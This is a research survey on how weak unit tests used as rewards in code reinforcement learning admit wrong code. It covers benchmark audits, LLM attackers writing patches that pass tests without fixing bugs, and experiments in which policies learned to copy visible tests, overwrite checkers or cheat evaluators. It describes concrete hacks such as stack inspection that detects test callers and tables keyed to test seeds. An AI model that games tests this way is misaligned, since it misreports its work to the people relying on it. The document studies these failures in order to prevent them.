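Because the reference solution supplies the expected outputs, any bug in it produces wrong tests. The EvalPlus paper reports 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. One solution checks whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets makes it reject the 31st of every month. A correct program then fails the test for 31 December 1999. Some of the original MBPP tests were wrong too, so EvalPlus cut MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378.

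Zhang found several more ways for correct code to fail the remaining tests:

- One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites its running maximum, so it gives 0 for "Aaa", where the right answer is 1. Nearly half of the extra tests for the task (48 of 102) expect an answer that a correct program would not give.
- Another task specifies that the input is a whole number, but three of the extra inputs are decimals such as 1000000.0, which crash reasonable solutions.
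- A task about balanced brackets doesn't say whether an empty string counts as balanced, yet a test requires one particular answer.
- Some programs are correct but too slow for the largest extra inputs.

Excluding failures that Zhang traced to defects like these lowers the pooled rate from 15.3% to 13.7%. A more thorough review suggests the true correction may be larger. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned reward in one set of training runs but failed the extra tests, and confirmed 47.6% of them as wrong. The average of the per-task rates was higher, at 81%, because a few tasks with bad extra tests produced a large share of the disputed programs.

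So the tasks with the highest leakiness are the first to check by hand. If every sample fails the same extra test, the test may be wrong, but the samples may also share a mistake, and only reading the task will show which. It also makes sense to run both the original and the extra tests, because the two suites have no test in common on 313 of the 378 MBPP tasks, and 1.4% of the programs rewarded in Zhang's training runs for passing the extra tests failed the original ones.

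### Asking a model to break the tests

Repository bug fixes are harder to audit this way because their inputs are often whole program states that a simple mutation tool cannot generate. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) instead uses a language model as an attacker. The model sees the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, then proposes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan uses the task's own container to run the patches that the model is confident about.

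A patch that passes the tests may be correct, so Rajan compares it with the reference solution in two stages. The first compares their text, ignoring spacing and comments, and removes copies of the reference fix. In the second, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which inputs the issue describes. The script runs on both the reference solution and the patch, and the task counts as hackable if their results differ on any input.

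Passing patches need to be compared with the reference fix because some of them are correct. The first attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, passed the tests on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on three of them only by submitting the real fix. When Rajan hid the reference solution from a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the right one, and the model may also have memorised some fixes.

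| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the reference | Tasks where the difference appears on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

These figures come from the paper's third version, published in November 2026. The first version, from June, lacked the execution check and reported 28.6%. Other papers, including Zhang's, still quote the older results.

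Some of the passing patches are blatant hacks. One in the astronomy library astropy inspected the call stack and behaved correctly only when the caller was one of two test functions. One in Django returned the bytes "memoryview" for every object of a certain type, regardless of its contents. Other patches are debatable. One Django issue concerns a function that mishandles an empty list of fields. The reference solution handles any empty collection, while the attacker's patch handles only an empty list, which is all the issue mentions. The stricter column is useful because of cases like this. Rajan also read the first attacker's patches by hand and found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3%.

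The percentages depend as much on the attacker as on the tests. An attacker that can read the tests could, with enough effort, write a patch that recognises them on almost any task, so a stronger model will tend to find more such patches. A policy in training usually can't see the hidden tests, and its easiest way to earn reward may well be to fix the bug. The 57.8% figure is best read as a warning about what a capable policy could exploit if it learned what the tests check.

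The sample is also small. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset and dropped one whose reference solution did not work. The remaining 49 all come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Even if they were a random sample, a result of 22.4% from 49 tasks would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 36%. A model wrote the probe scripts, and they may miss differences, so the count of differing patches for a given attacker is a lower bound.

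Rajan also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on newer benchmarks, giving it one attempt with access to the tests and one without. A patch counted as a successful attack only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. The model succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, whose maintainers had just spent 404 engineer-hours repairing it. One of its patches replaced a query rewriter with a table of the 16 tested queries. The model succeeded on only 9 of 112 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark with tests written from scratch, and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

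### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack shows only what the tests permit, so Rajan examined data that developers had already used for training to see what the tests had actually rewarded. The SWE-smith project, which creates tasks by planting bugs in real repositories, released 5,016 agent runs used to fine-tune the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers had kept each run because the final patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as a reward.

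Rajan probed 873 of these patches, each for a different task and textually different from the reference fix. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input the issue describes. A model then reviewed this last group and classified 60 patches, or 6.9% of the 873, as wrong fixes. It classified most of the others as harmless, such as those that differed in ordering or formatting. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

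A second model marked 56 of the same 60 patches as wrong, along with 32 others. The rate is 6.4% if we count only the patches both models marked as wrong, and 10.5% if we count those that either did. No person labelled any of the patches. The rate among all passing patches would be slightly lower, because Rajan left out the roughly 7% that matched the reference fix.

Rajan repeated the audit on training data from R2E-Gym, which builds its tasks from real changes to open-source projects. The reviewer judged 26 of 485 patches (5.4%) to be wrong fixes. In Open-SWE-Traces, a newer dataset from Nvidia, the figure was 9 of 384 (2.3%) under a stricter review.

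All of the following patches passed their tests and ended up in training data:

- A patch skipped any path containing `root[4]['b'][2]`, the exact path that the test checks. This is a hard-coded exception, and any other path with the same problem still gives the wrong result.
- Another patch identified the state of the random number generator to recognise the seeds used in the test, then returned answers from a table that the agent had written.
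- A registry of lexers, components that split source code into tokens, loaded only 400 of the 589 available.
- A web framework set a cookie on every subdomain when the option `wild_domain=False` should have prevented exactly that.

The first two are code written to fit the tests. The lexer and cookie patches may be genuine but incomplete attempts, and the cookie bug would be easy to miss in use until it caused a security problem. SWE-smith's data also included an authentication endpoint that no longer checked whether a request used HTTPS.

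A rate of 5% to 7% is tolerable for many purposes. But these runs came from models that were mostly trying to solve the problem, so the rate is a reasonable estimate of how much wrong code the tests reward only at the start of training, before there is any pressure to exploit them.

### Correct code that the tests reject

An audit can find false negatives only if it examines code that failed. OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks did this, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the description did not ask for. In another 18.8%, they checked for additional features. One task in this second group comes from the mathematics library SymPy, where a single change fixed three separate issues with the same function. The task describes only one of the issues but the tests cover all three, so a model can fix the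 described issue and still fail.

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct code are bound to be more common among those. About 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws, which is 16% of the full benchmark. That is a minimum, since the other 362 tasks may also contain flaws.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate group of engineers, five to a task, confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

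Most of these tasks have overly strict tests or leave out requirements that the tests enforce. The agents and engineers disagreed most about weak tests, which the agents considered the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Weak tests may be harder to notice in this kind of review, because a failed attempt prompts someone to ask whether the test was fair, while a passing attempt looks like a success.

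None of these percentages is a false-negative rate, because a task with an unfair test may still accept some correct solutions, including those from a model that remembers the original fix. The audits identify tasks that may reject correct code, but they don't measure how much correct code those tasks reject.

### Why TestJack finds more wrong code

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, found far more wrong code among passing solutions than Rajan did. They examined 4,487 passing attempts by recent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models on five benchmarks and concluded that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. It was highest on SWE-Marathon, at 53.6%, though that benchmark had only 28 passing attempts.

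TestJack audits one patch at a time and refutes it if it finds one valid test that the patch fails. An agent splits the task description into separate requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate and writes a test for each suspected violation. The reference solution must pass the test and the patch must fail it. A second agent then compares the test with the task description, without using the reference solution to infer what the task requires, and rejects the test if it demands something the task does not.

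On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack's 7.6% and Rajan's 57.8% differ mostly because they count different things. For TestJack, Yao and colleagues counted attempts by a model that was trying to solve the task, while Rajan counted tasks on which an attacker that had seen the tests could get at least one different patch through. A task can be easy to hack even if nearly every ordinary attempt at it is correct. Memorised fixes may also have kept the 7.6% low.

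DeepSWE is more puzzling, because Rajan also audited ordinary passing attempts there and confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong. The intermediate results help explain the difference. Rajan's probes found that 542 of those patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to TestJack's 43.5%. Two models then screened the differences, and 47 patches were labelled wrong by both. A stricter review confirmed 12 of these as wrong, found 20 harmless and left 15 unresolved.

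The two audits used different models and attempts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that they differ more in which departures from the reference they count as errors than in how often they find departures. Rajan's figure is a deliberate lower bound. TestJack requires a patch to meet every requirement, including those only implied by the task and the project's documentation. This standard is closer to the definition of robust code, but it makes the result depend heavily on how a model interprets an ambiguous description.

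A cheaper variant of TestJack shows how much that reading matters. It audits only a few attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE, the full audit refuted 1,240 attempts. The variant refuted 1,822, but the full audit confirmed only about half of those. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. A developer comparing two test suites should therefore use the same audit on both rather than compare rates from different papers.

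### From raw counts to J

Leakiness is the share of passing code that is wrong. Youden's index is calculated from the share of wrong code that passes, which can be very different, and the share of correct code that fails. TestJack's results for SWE-bench Verified show how to get from leakiness to the share of wrong code that passes.

Of the model's 1,000 attempts, 805 passed, and the audit refuted 61 of those. That leaves 744 correct patches accepted, 61 wrong patches accepted and 195 patches rejected. Yao and colleagues did not audit the rejected patches, so the number of correct ones among them is unknown. The table shows results for assumed values of 0, 50 and 100.

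| | 0 correct patches rejected | 50 correct patches rejected | 100 correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 744 | 744 | 744 |
| Wrong, accepted | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Correct, rejected (assumed) | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong, rejected | 195 | 145 | 95 |
| False-positive rate | 61/256 = 24% | 61/206 = 30% | 61/156 = 39% |
| False-negative rate | 0/744 = 0% | 50/794 = 6% | 100/844 = 12% |
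| J | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Between 24% and 39% of the wrong patches pass the tests. Only 7.6% of the passing patches are wrong, mainly because most of this model's patches are correct.

The assumption about rejected patches affects both error rates. Each correct patch among the 195 rejected adds a false negative and shrinks the pool of wrong code, so the same 61 false positives become a larger fraction of that pool. OpenAI's audit suggests that the right-hand column is plausible. It found about 75 tasks whose tests were too strict or checked for extra features, and with two attempts per task, those could account for up to 150 rejections. But models pass some of these tasks, and some of their failed attempts are wrong.

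A small manual review would narrow the range. Suppose engineers checked a random 50 of the 195 rejected patches against the task descriptions and found 13 correct. They would then estimate that about 51 of the 195 were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31 to 77, which would rule out both the left-hand and right-hand columns.

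## What training on weak tests does to the model

A model trained on tests that accept brittle code should learn to write some brittle code. How much it learns to write varies widely between experiments. In one, weak tests raised the training score by more than 8 points but made almost no difference to the finished model. In another, a model learned to pass 92% of its tests, but a stricter check approved fewer than 2% of its solutions. Most of this variation comes from differences in the kind of error the reward made and how much chance the model had to find it.

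### Two arms that differ only in their tests

Zhang ran the most direct comparison, using the same MBPP and MBPP+ tests as in the leakiness audit. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks in two sets of five runs, a weak arm and a strong arm. The arms differed only in the tests used for the reward: the weak arm used the original tests, and the strong arm used the extra MBPP+ tests instead. Both used the same tasks, seeds and settings, with 400 steps per run, eight rollouts per group and no KL penalty. Zhang then scored both arms on 128 held-out MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval tasks, always with the extra tests, and repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

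The weak arm earned 8.37 points more reward during training. According to Zhang's figures, 50.0% of rollouts in the weak arm passed both sets of tests and another 8.8% passed only the original tests. In the strong arm, 50.4% passed the extra tests. Code that deserved its reward was therefore about equally common in both arms, and the weak arm's additional reward came from programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These are called disputed programs here, since some fail only because an extra test is defective.

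On the held-out tasks, the strong arm finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Before running the experiment, Zhang had publicly committed to treating a gap reliably below 1.5 points as benign. The upper end of the interval is about half that threshold, so the gap is benign by that standard.

The standard was generous, though. Training improved both arms by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval. A true gap of 0.75 points, which the data cannot quite exclude, would be about a third of the total improvement. The experiment rules out serious harm at this scale, but weak tests could still have prevented a fair part of an already small gain.

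The weak arm also rewarded few wrong programs. Zhang confirmed that 47.6% of the disputed programs were wrong, which amounts to about 7% of all rewarded rollouts in the weak arm. The share might be a little higher because some cases stayed unresolved. Zhang first estimated that 68.8% of the disputed programs were wrong, and this figure fell with each revision of the audit rules, which could only reclassify wrong programs as acceptable. The confirmed shares in the other two model families were 45.4% and 62.8%, though the second was audited less thoroughly. Because many disputed programs were acceptable, the strong arm sometimes denied reward to correct code. Zhang therefore compared two imperfect rewards, so the harm from false positives alone may be somewhat larger than 0.20 points.

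The leakiness audit done before training predicted well which tasks would produce disputed programs. Across tasks, the rank correlation between leakiness and the share of rewarded rollouts that were disputed was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the tasks identically. Adjusting for task difficulty barely changed it (0.79), and the correlations for the other two families were 0.81 and 0.70. On training tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

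It is easier to predict where weak tests will reward wrong code than to predict how much that will harm the model. On 47 held-out tasks with leaky tests, which let wrong code pass, models trained on strong tests scored 1.60 points higher than those trained on weak tests. On the 81 tasks with clean tests, they led by only 0.03. This pattern would be expected if models learned bad habits from weak tests, but five tasks supplied 60% of the difference, and in the DeepSeek family the model trained on weak tests scored 1.39 points higher on the leaky tasks. Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data and draws no causal conclusion from it.

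### Selection, not learning

Zhang describes what happened as selection rather than learning, meaning that the tests let through mistakes the model was already making. If the model had learned to exploit the tests, it would have written more and more of the wrong programs that earned reward.

Several observations favour selection. Disputed programs made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. For 11 recurring errors, Zhang also sampled programs from the three untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11 errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as it was after training (7 of the 11 when the three model families are pooled). The policy also did not converge on a single trick. For the most frequent of these errors,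 all 55 confirmed-wrong programs had different code, and a search for signs of deliberate exploitation found none.

The 15% share hardly changed in two of the three families, which roughly fits the simple assumption that robust and brittle programs keep their original ratio. It fell slightly in the third. In theory, the share would shrink if all reward errors were random, and it might change a lot if the most common passing program took over on each task.

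GRPO rarely had a robust program to reward on the leakiest tasks, where every passing sample in the audit had been disputed. Among groups with both passing and failing rollouts, only 14.9% on these tasks contained a program that passed both suites, compared with 98.8% on clean tasks. Across all tasks, about 12% of the groups with any passing rollout had only disputed ones, so in those groups GRPO reinforced only code that the extra tests reject.

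This also limits what we can conclude from a flat share. On a task where nearly every passing program is already disputed, the share has little room to rise, even if the policy writes such programs more often. Zhang found one hint of such an increase in longer runs with the Llama model. Disputed programs rose by about 0.16 percentage points of all rollouts per 100 steps under one estimation method, but under another the rise was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the rise came early, when the overall pass rate was also climbing.

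Those longer runs were a preregistered test of whether 400 steps had been too few. Zhang trained both arms for 800 steps in the DeepSeek and Llama families, with three seeds each, and again found no growth in the disputed share. The DeepSeek result is fairly informative because those runs could have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama runs would have missed a four-point rise over the whole of training about 63% of the time.

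### A short training run

Each task came up only about three times in a run's four hundred steps. The 2,821 disputed programs were 8.82% of the weak arm's rollouts, which implies about 32,000 rollouts across five runs, or 6,400 per run. With groups of eight, that is 800 groups for 250 tasks. A wrong program that works on only one task therefore had about three chances to be reinforced, so the policy was unlikely to learn to exploit such programs.

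Test quality was probably not the main limit on these runs either. Even in the weak arm, about 41% of rollouts failed the original tests, so most of what the policy still had to learn was how to pass them. Weak tests matter most when almost every rollout passes, and Zhang's models were far from that point.

Zhang explicitly limits the result to small models, short tasks and short runs. Zhang also cites work by Zhao and colleagues that gives one reason for caution. For agents carrying out long programming projects, they found that the gap between apparent and verified success widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code.

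### Errors injected at random

Other researchers have deliberately added errors to a good reward, which lets them choose the error rate. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the full test suite's verdict as correct and flipped it at random before using it as the reward. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs per setting.

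| Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, but there is weaker evidence for the other half of the theory, that errors only slow training when J is positive. When training stopped, the model with J at 0.7 had made less than three quarters of the progress it made with a perfect reward. It might have caught up with more training, but the run was too short to tell, and a developer with a fixed budget would get the worse model either way.

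False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. The theory can account for this early in training. When only 12.8% of rollouts are correct, a scorer that rejects most correct code rewards very few programs, so each success stands out from its group. For large groups, J/σ is then about 1.6, compared with 0.7 for a scorer that accepts most wrong code. (Late in training the theory favours the scorer with no false negatives, but these runs ended long before that.)

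Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters how random errors are grouped. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. In their main series, each time a task came up, they reversed every test result for its group of rollouts with some probability. Clean training raised the validation score from 0.487 to 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the score stayed within 1 point of the clean result. At 30% it was 2 points lower, and beyond that it dropped sharply. The confidence intervals are wide, and at 20% the true loss could be as much as 2.9 points.

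At a fixed error rate of 10%, the grouping of errors seemed to matter. The best validation score was 0.891 when errors hit whole groups, 0.864 when they hit single rollouts and 0.854 when they hit individual test results, compared with 0.900 with no errors. These figures come from few runs, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Reversing a whole group reverses all its advantages, so over many visits the average update still points in the right direction but is weaker. An error on one rollout can create a signal where there should be none. If all eight programs in a group are correct, GRPO should give each an advantage of zero. Reversing one result gives that correct program an advantage of −2.65, while reversing all eight keeps the rewards equal and the advantages at zero.

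Neither experiment provides much evidence about weak tests. Both used errors redrawn at random, and Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled runs do not model persistent blind spots. They also measured success with the original MBPP tests, so brittle code that passes those tests counts as a success.

Plesner and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of persistent errors when they replaced the test runner with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter predictor and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The loss with the smaller predictor was far larger than the loss from 30% random errors. Each figure comes from a single run. The two predictors also differed in both how often they were wrong and what they got wrong, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of error rate from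 that of error type.

Real training can also succeed with tests that contain many errors. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated contest-style problems, had several models solve each one, and took the most common output on each test input as the expected answer. In a human audit of 150 of the problems, 87.3% of these expected answers were right. Reinforcement learning on tests made this way still raised scores on LiveCodeBench v6, a benchmark of contest problems, from 59.1% to 63.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 53.5% to 55.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Majority voting goes wrong when several models share a mistake, so these errors are unlikely to be random. Wu and colleagues did not compare this with training on corrected tests, so how much the errors affected the scores is unknown.

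### When one habit works on every task

In each of the large failures, the policy could earn undeserved reward on many tasks by doing the same thing, which was not true of Zhang's disputed programs.

The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues are the clearest example. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word "Certainly" earned a reward, and 0.6% when "python" did. The damage roughly tracked the product of how often the policy initially produced the rewarded feature and how much advantage the feature brought. When a feature earned the false reward only half the time, its advantage was too small for the policy to exploit it.

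The policy found these features quickly. Egashira and colleagues scored 256 rollouts per step, and their checker for near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, after about 12,800 rollouts. One of Zhang's 400-step runs produced half as many rollouts, but the more important difference is that every one of Egashira's rollouts could reinforce the same behavior, because a near miss passed on every problem.

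*The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result for code. The paper studies distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher, and uses plain GRPO without a teacher as a baseline. The student, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, trained on about 4,000 problems from MBPP and APPS, another collection of programming problems. It received a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. The MBPP prompts included the test assertions.

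After training, the baseline passed the tests on 92.0% of 500 new MBPP problems, a remarkably high rate for a model of that size. According to Zimmer and colleagues, it did this by copying the tests from the prompt into its code. Only 1.8% of its solutions met their stricter measure, which requires a solution to pass the tests and also satisfy a judge model that looks for errors in the reasoning.

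Three other versions of the training kept the student close to a teacher with 7 billion parameters. Two subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to how far the student's output diverged from the teacher's. The third, the paper's own method, penalised any solution whose probability under the teacher, averaged over the text so far, fell too low at any point.

| Training | Passed the tests | Also satisfied the judge |
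|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 92.0% | 1.8% |
| Small penalty for leaving the teacher | 74.4% | 14.4% |
| Tenfold larger penalty | 50.4% | 34.0% |
| Limit on the worst departure from the teacher | 45.6% | 34.2% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the pass rate halves while the share of approved solutions grows nineteenfold. Choosing between these models by pass rate would therefore have selected the one with the smallest share of approved solutions.

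The 1.8% figure is uncertain because it comes from a judge model, and Zimmer and colleagues give no results on held-out tests, so some of the rejected programs may have worked. A person checked 60 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of them, but those verdicts, like the judge's published instructions, were for mathematics problems. Still, the same judge approved about a third of all solutions from the better students, so it was not rejecting code indiscriminately. A gap of 90 points is hard to explain unless the model learned to cheat.

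This model was trained on about 480,000 rollouts (15 passes over 4,000 problems, with eight attempts at each), some 75 times as many as in one of Zhang's runs. It could also use a trick that worked wherever the tests were visible, including on new problems. The two experiments also used different models, data and learning rates, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

### Three kinds of error

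Gupta and Joshi's survey offers a way to reconcile these results, by sorting reward errors according to what the policy can do with them.

Random errors mostly slow learning down, though there are exceptions. In one reviewed study, Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics almost normally with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, reaching 72.0% instead of 75.9% on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

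Exploitable errors are false positives that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce them. These are the false positives that cause plateaus and collapse, even when they are rare at first. They can occur without anyone introducing them deliberately. One judge model tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and a policy trained against it ended up answering with only the words "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. In training against another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

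The remaining errors are systematic but don't reward any general strategy. A wrong answer in the answer key, for example, penalises the right answer to one question but teaches the policy nothing useful about other questions. In one set of experiments, replacing correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Most systematic false negatives are fairly harmless too. When a checker rejected correct answers written in English, the policy switched to Chinese.

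Gupta and Joshi put Zhang's leaky tests in this last group. That fits the data, but the label describes one outcome and may not be a lasting property of the tests. A policy trained on each task hundreds of times might well learn a wrong program that passes. When deciding which flaws to fix first, it may be more useful to ask whether a single habit would earn undeserved reward across many tasks. Copying visible tests or tampering with a shared test runner would, but overlooking one edge case in one function would not. General bad habits, such as returning a default value instead of raising an error, fall in between, since they earn undeserved reward wherever the tests never check for errors. None of the experiments here isolates that case.

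Whether a policy finds an exploit also depends a good deal on how it behaves before reinforcement learning begins. In work covered by the survey, Khalifa and colleagues trained models in a setting where the policy could overwrite the code that checked its answers. Two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all, even after the fine-tuning.

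The model also needs to be able to earn reward honestly. Wu and Tang found that policies with access to their own evaluator sometimes tried to cheat, failed, gave up and later cheated successfully, most readily on tasks where legitimate success was rare. Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Very hard tasks may therefore be risky in training for a reason unrelated to the quality of their tests, since a policy that almost never succeeds honestly gives up little reward by trying something else.

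The survey's account is persuasive, but it rests on narrow evidence. Of the 46 studies it covers that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, few go above 32 billion parameters, and most concern mathematics. Several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on reward errors for agents that work over many steps, as they do when fixing bugs in a repository. Rajan's attacks show that many of the tests for such fixes can be fooled, but it is still unknown how often a policy learns to fool them during training.

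### Effects beyond the training tasks

A flawed reward can change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the flaw, most simply by making it less capable. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Cai and colleagues in which Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% when the model was trained with uncorrected reward errors.

More worryingly, a model rewarded for exploiting weak tests may become less trustworthy in general. Zhang cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model that learns to hack its reward can become broadly misaligned, acting against its developers' intentions well outside the tasks where it learned to cheat.

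The kind of wrong code that the tests reward matters here. Zhang's disputed programs read like honest attempts, and Zhang suggests that they lack the cheating that seems to drive the wider effect, although the experiment did not test this. On that view, a suite that misses an edge case mostly produces code that misses it too, and the wider risk comes from rewarding tampering or code tailored to the tests. A developer who can fix only some flaws would then have two reasons to start with those that allow cheating, because they carry the wider risk and also do the most damage to performance.

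Correcting the reward afterwards may not remove everything the model has learned. Zhang describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which one branch used an accurate reward. The rate of cheating in that branch fell to 3%, but the model still had the capability it had internalised. A low cheating rate under a good reward is therefore weak evidence about what the same model would do under a bad one. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating can also pass from one model to another through training data, even when only about one example in eighty contains it.

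Gupta and Joshi report tests of 13 frontier models on tasks in which an agent uses software tools and a script grades the result. Depending on the model, agents were caught exploiting flaws in the grading in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Some leading models therefore exploit a weak grader often enough to distort its scores. The tests did not trace the differences between models back to training, so they do not show how much of the cheating came from flawed rewards.

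## Writing and repairing tests that reject brittle code

The direct remedy for tests that reward brittle code is to add tests that the brittle code fails. Language models can write such tests in bulk, but a new test may reject correct programs, or may miss the wrong program that prompted it. A careful repair therefore has four steps:

1. Choose which suites to repair.
2. Generate new inputs.
3. Find the correct output for each input.
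4. Run each new test on the reference solution, which must pass, and on the wrong program it targets, which must fail.

### Choosing which suites to repair

In Zhang's training runs, 18 of the 250 test suites (7%) accounted for about half of the programs that earned reward but failed the extra tests. Repairing those suites could therefore remove about half of such programs. The ranking is fairly stable, since thirteen tasks were among the worst twenty in all five runs. Some of the 18 rank high only because the extra tests are faulty, and in those cases the extra tests may need repair instead. Flaws that a model could exploit across many tasks with a single habit should still be repaired first, however low they rank.

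Success rates are another easy way to find tasks that may have bad tests. *The Verification Horizon* reports that badly specified or badly tested tasks were much more common among those a Qwen model never solved than among those it solved often. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, created training tasks by removing working features from open-source projects and asking agents to rewrite them. A strong model attempted each task several times, and they kept only the tasks with both successes and failures. This rule is crude, because a task that every attempt passes may have weak tests or may just be easy. A developer who has time should inspect the test suites for tasks that every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

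### Generating inputs

For programming-contest problems, a model can write a program that generates test inputs instead of writing them one by one. In *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a validator, a short program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's constraints. For a problem about eating coloured candies from up to 50 boxes, the validator rejects an input with 51 boxes or a fourth colour. The model then writes a generator with separate functions for ordinary cases, edge cases, and large or awkward cases. Only inputs that pass the validator go on to the reference solution, which must also finish within a time limit. Depending on the model, 52% to 76% of the generated tests survived this stage.

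When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the tests, the new suites rejected 95.6% of a collection of wrong programs. The original tests in TACO, a dataset of contest problems, rejected 89.3%, and tests made by the EvalPlus method rejected 66.2%. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the tests, the new suites rejected 88.5%, slightly fewer than the originals. The wrong programs came from models of different sizes imitating programmers of different skill, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to catch.

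A property test checks a rule that every correct answer satisfies, so it doesn't need an expected output for each random or edge-case input. For a median, at least half of the numbers must be no larger than the result and at least half no smaller. The upper-middle program passes this test on [1, 2, 3, 4], because it returns 3, which satisfies the rule. It fails a test that the median changes sign when every number does, because it returns −2 for [−1, −2, −3, −4], where this rule requires −3.

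A developer can find missing test inputs by adding one small bug at a time to the reference solution and checking whether any test fails. Suppose the solution computes a median and the developer replaces `/ 2` with `// 2`, which makes Python round down. The input [1, 3] gives 2 either way, so a suite whose only even-length input is [1, 3] would miss the bug. The input [1, 2, 3, 4] exposes it, because the result is 2 instead of 2.5.

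Rajan applied the same idea to scientific tasks whose graders check output files. A script that needed no language model corrupted the reference solution's correct outputs in known ways, such as scaling values, shuffling rows or replacing numbers with NaN. Of 40 graders, 35 rejected every clearly wrong output. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward to a file with no valid locations for those minimums. Rajan's one-attempt attacks had not exposed any of these five graders.

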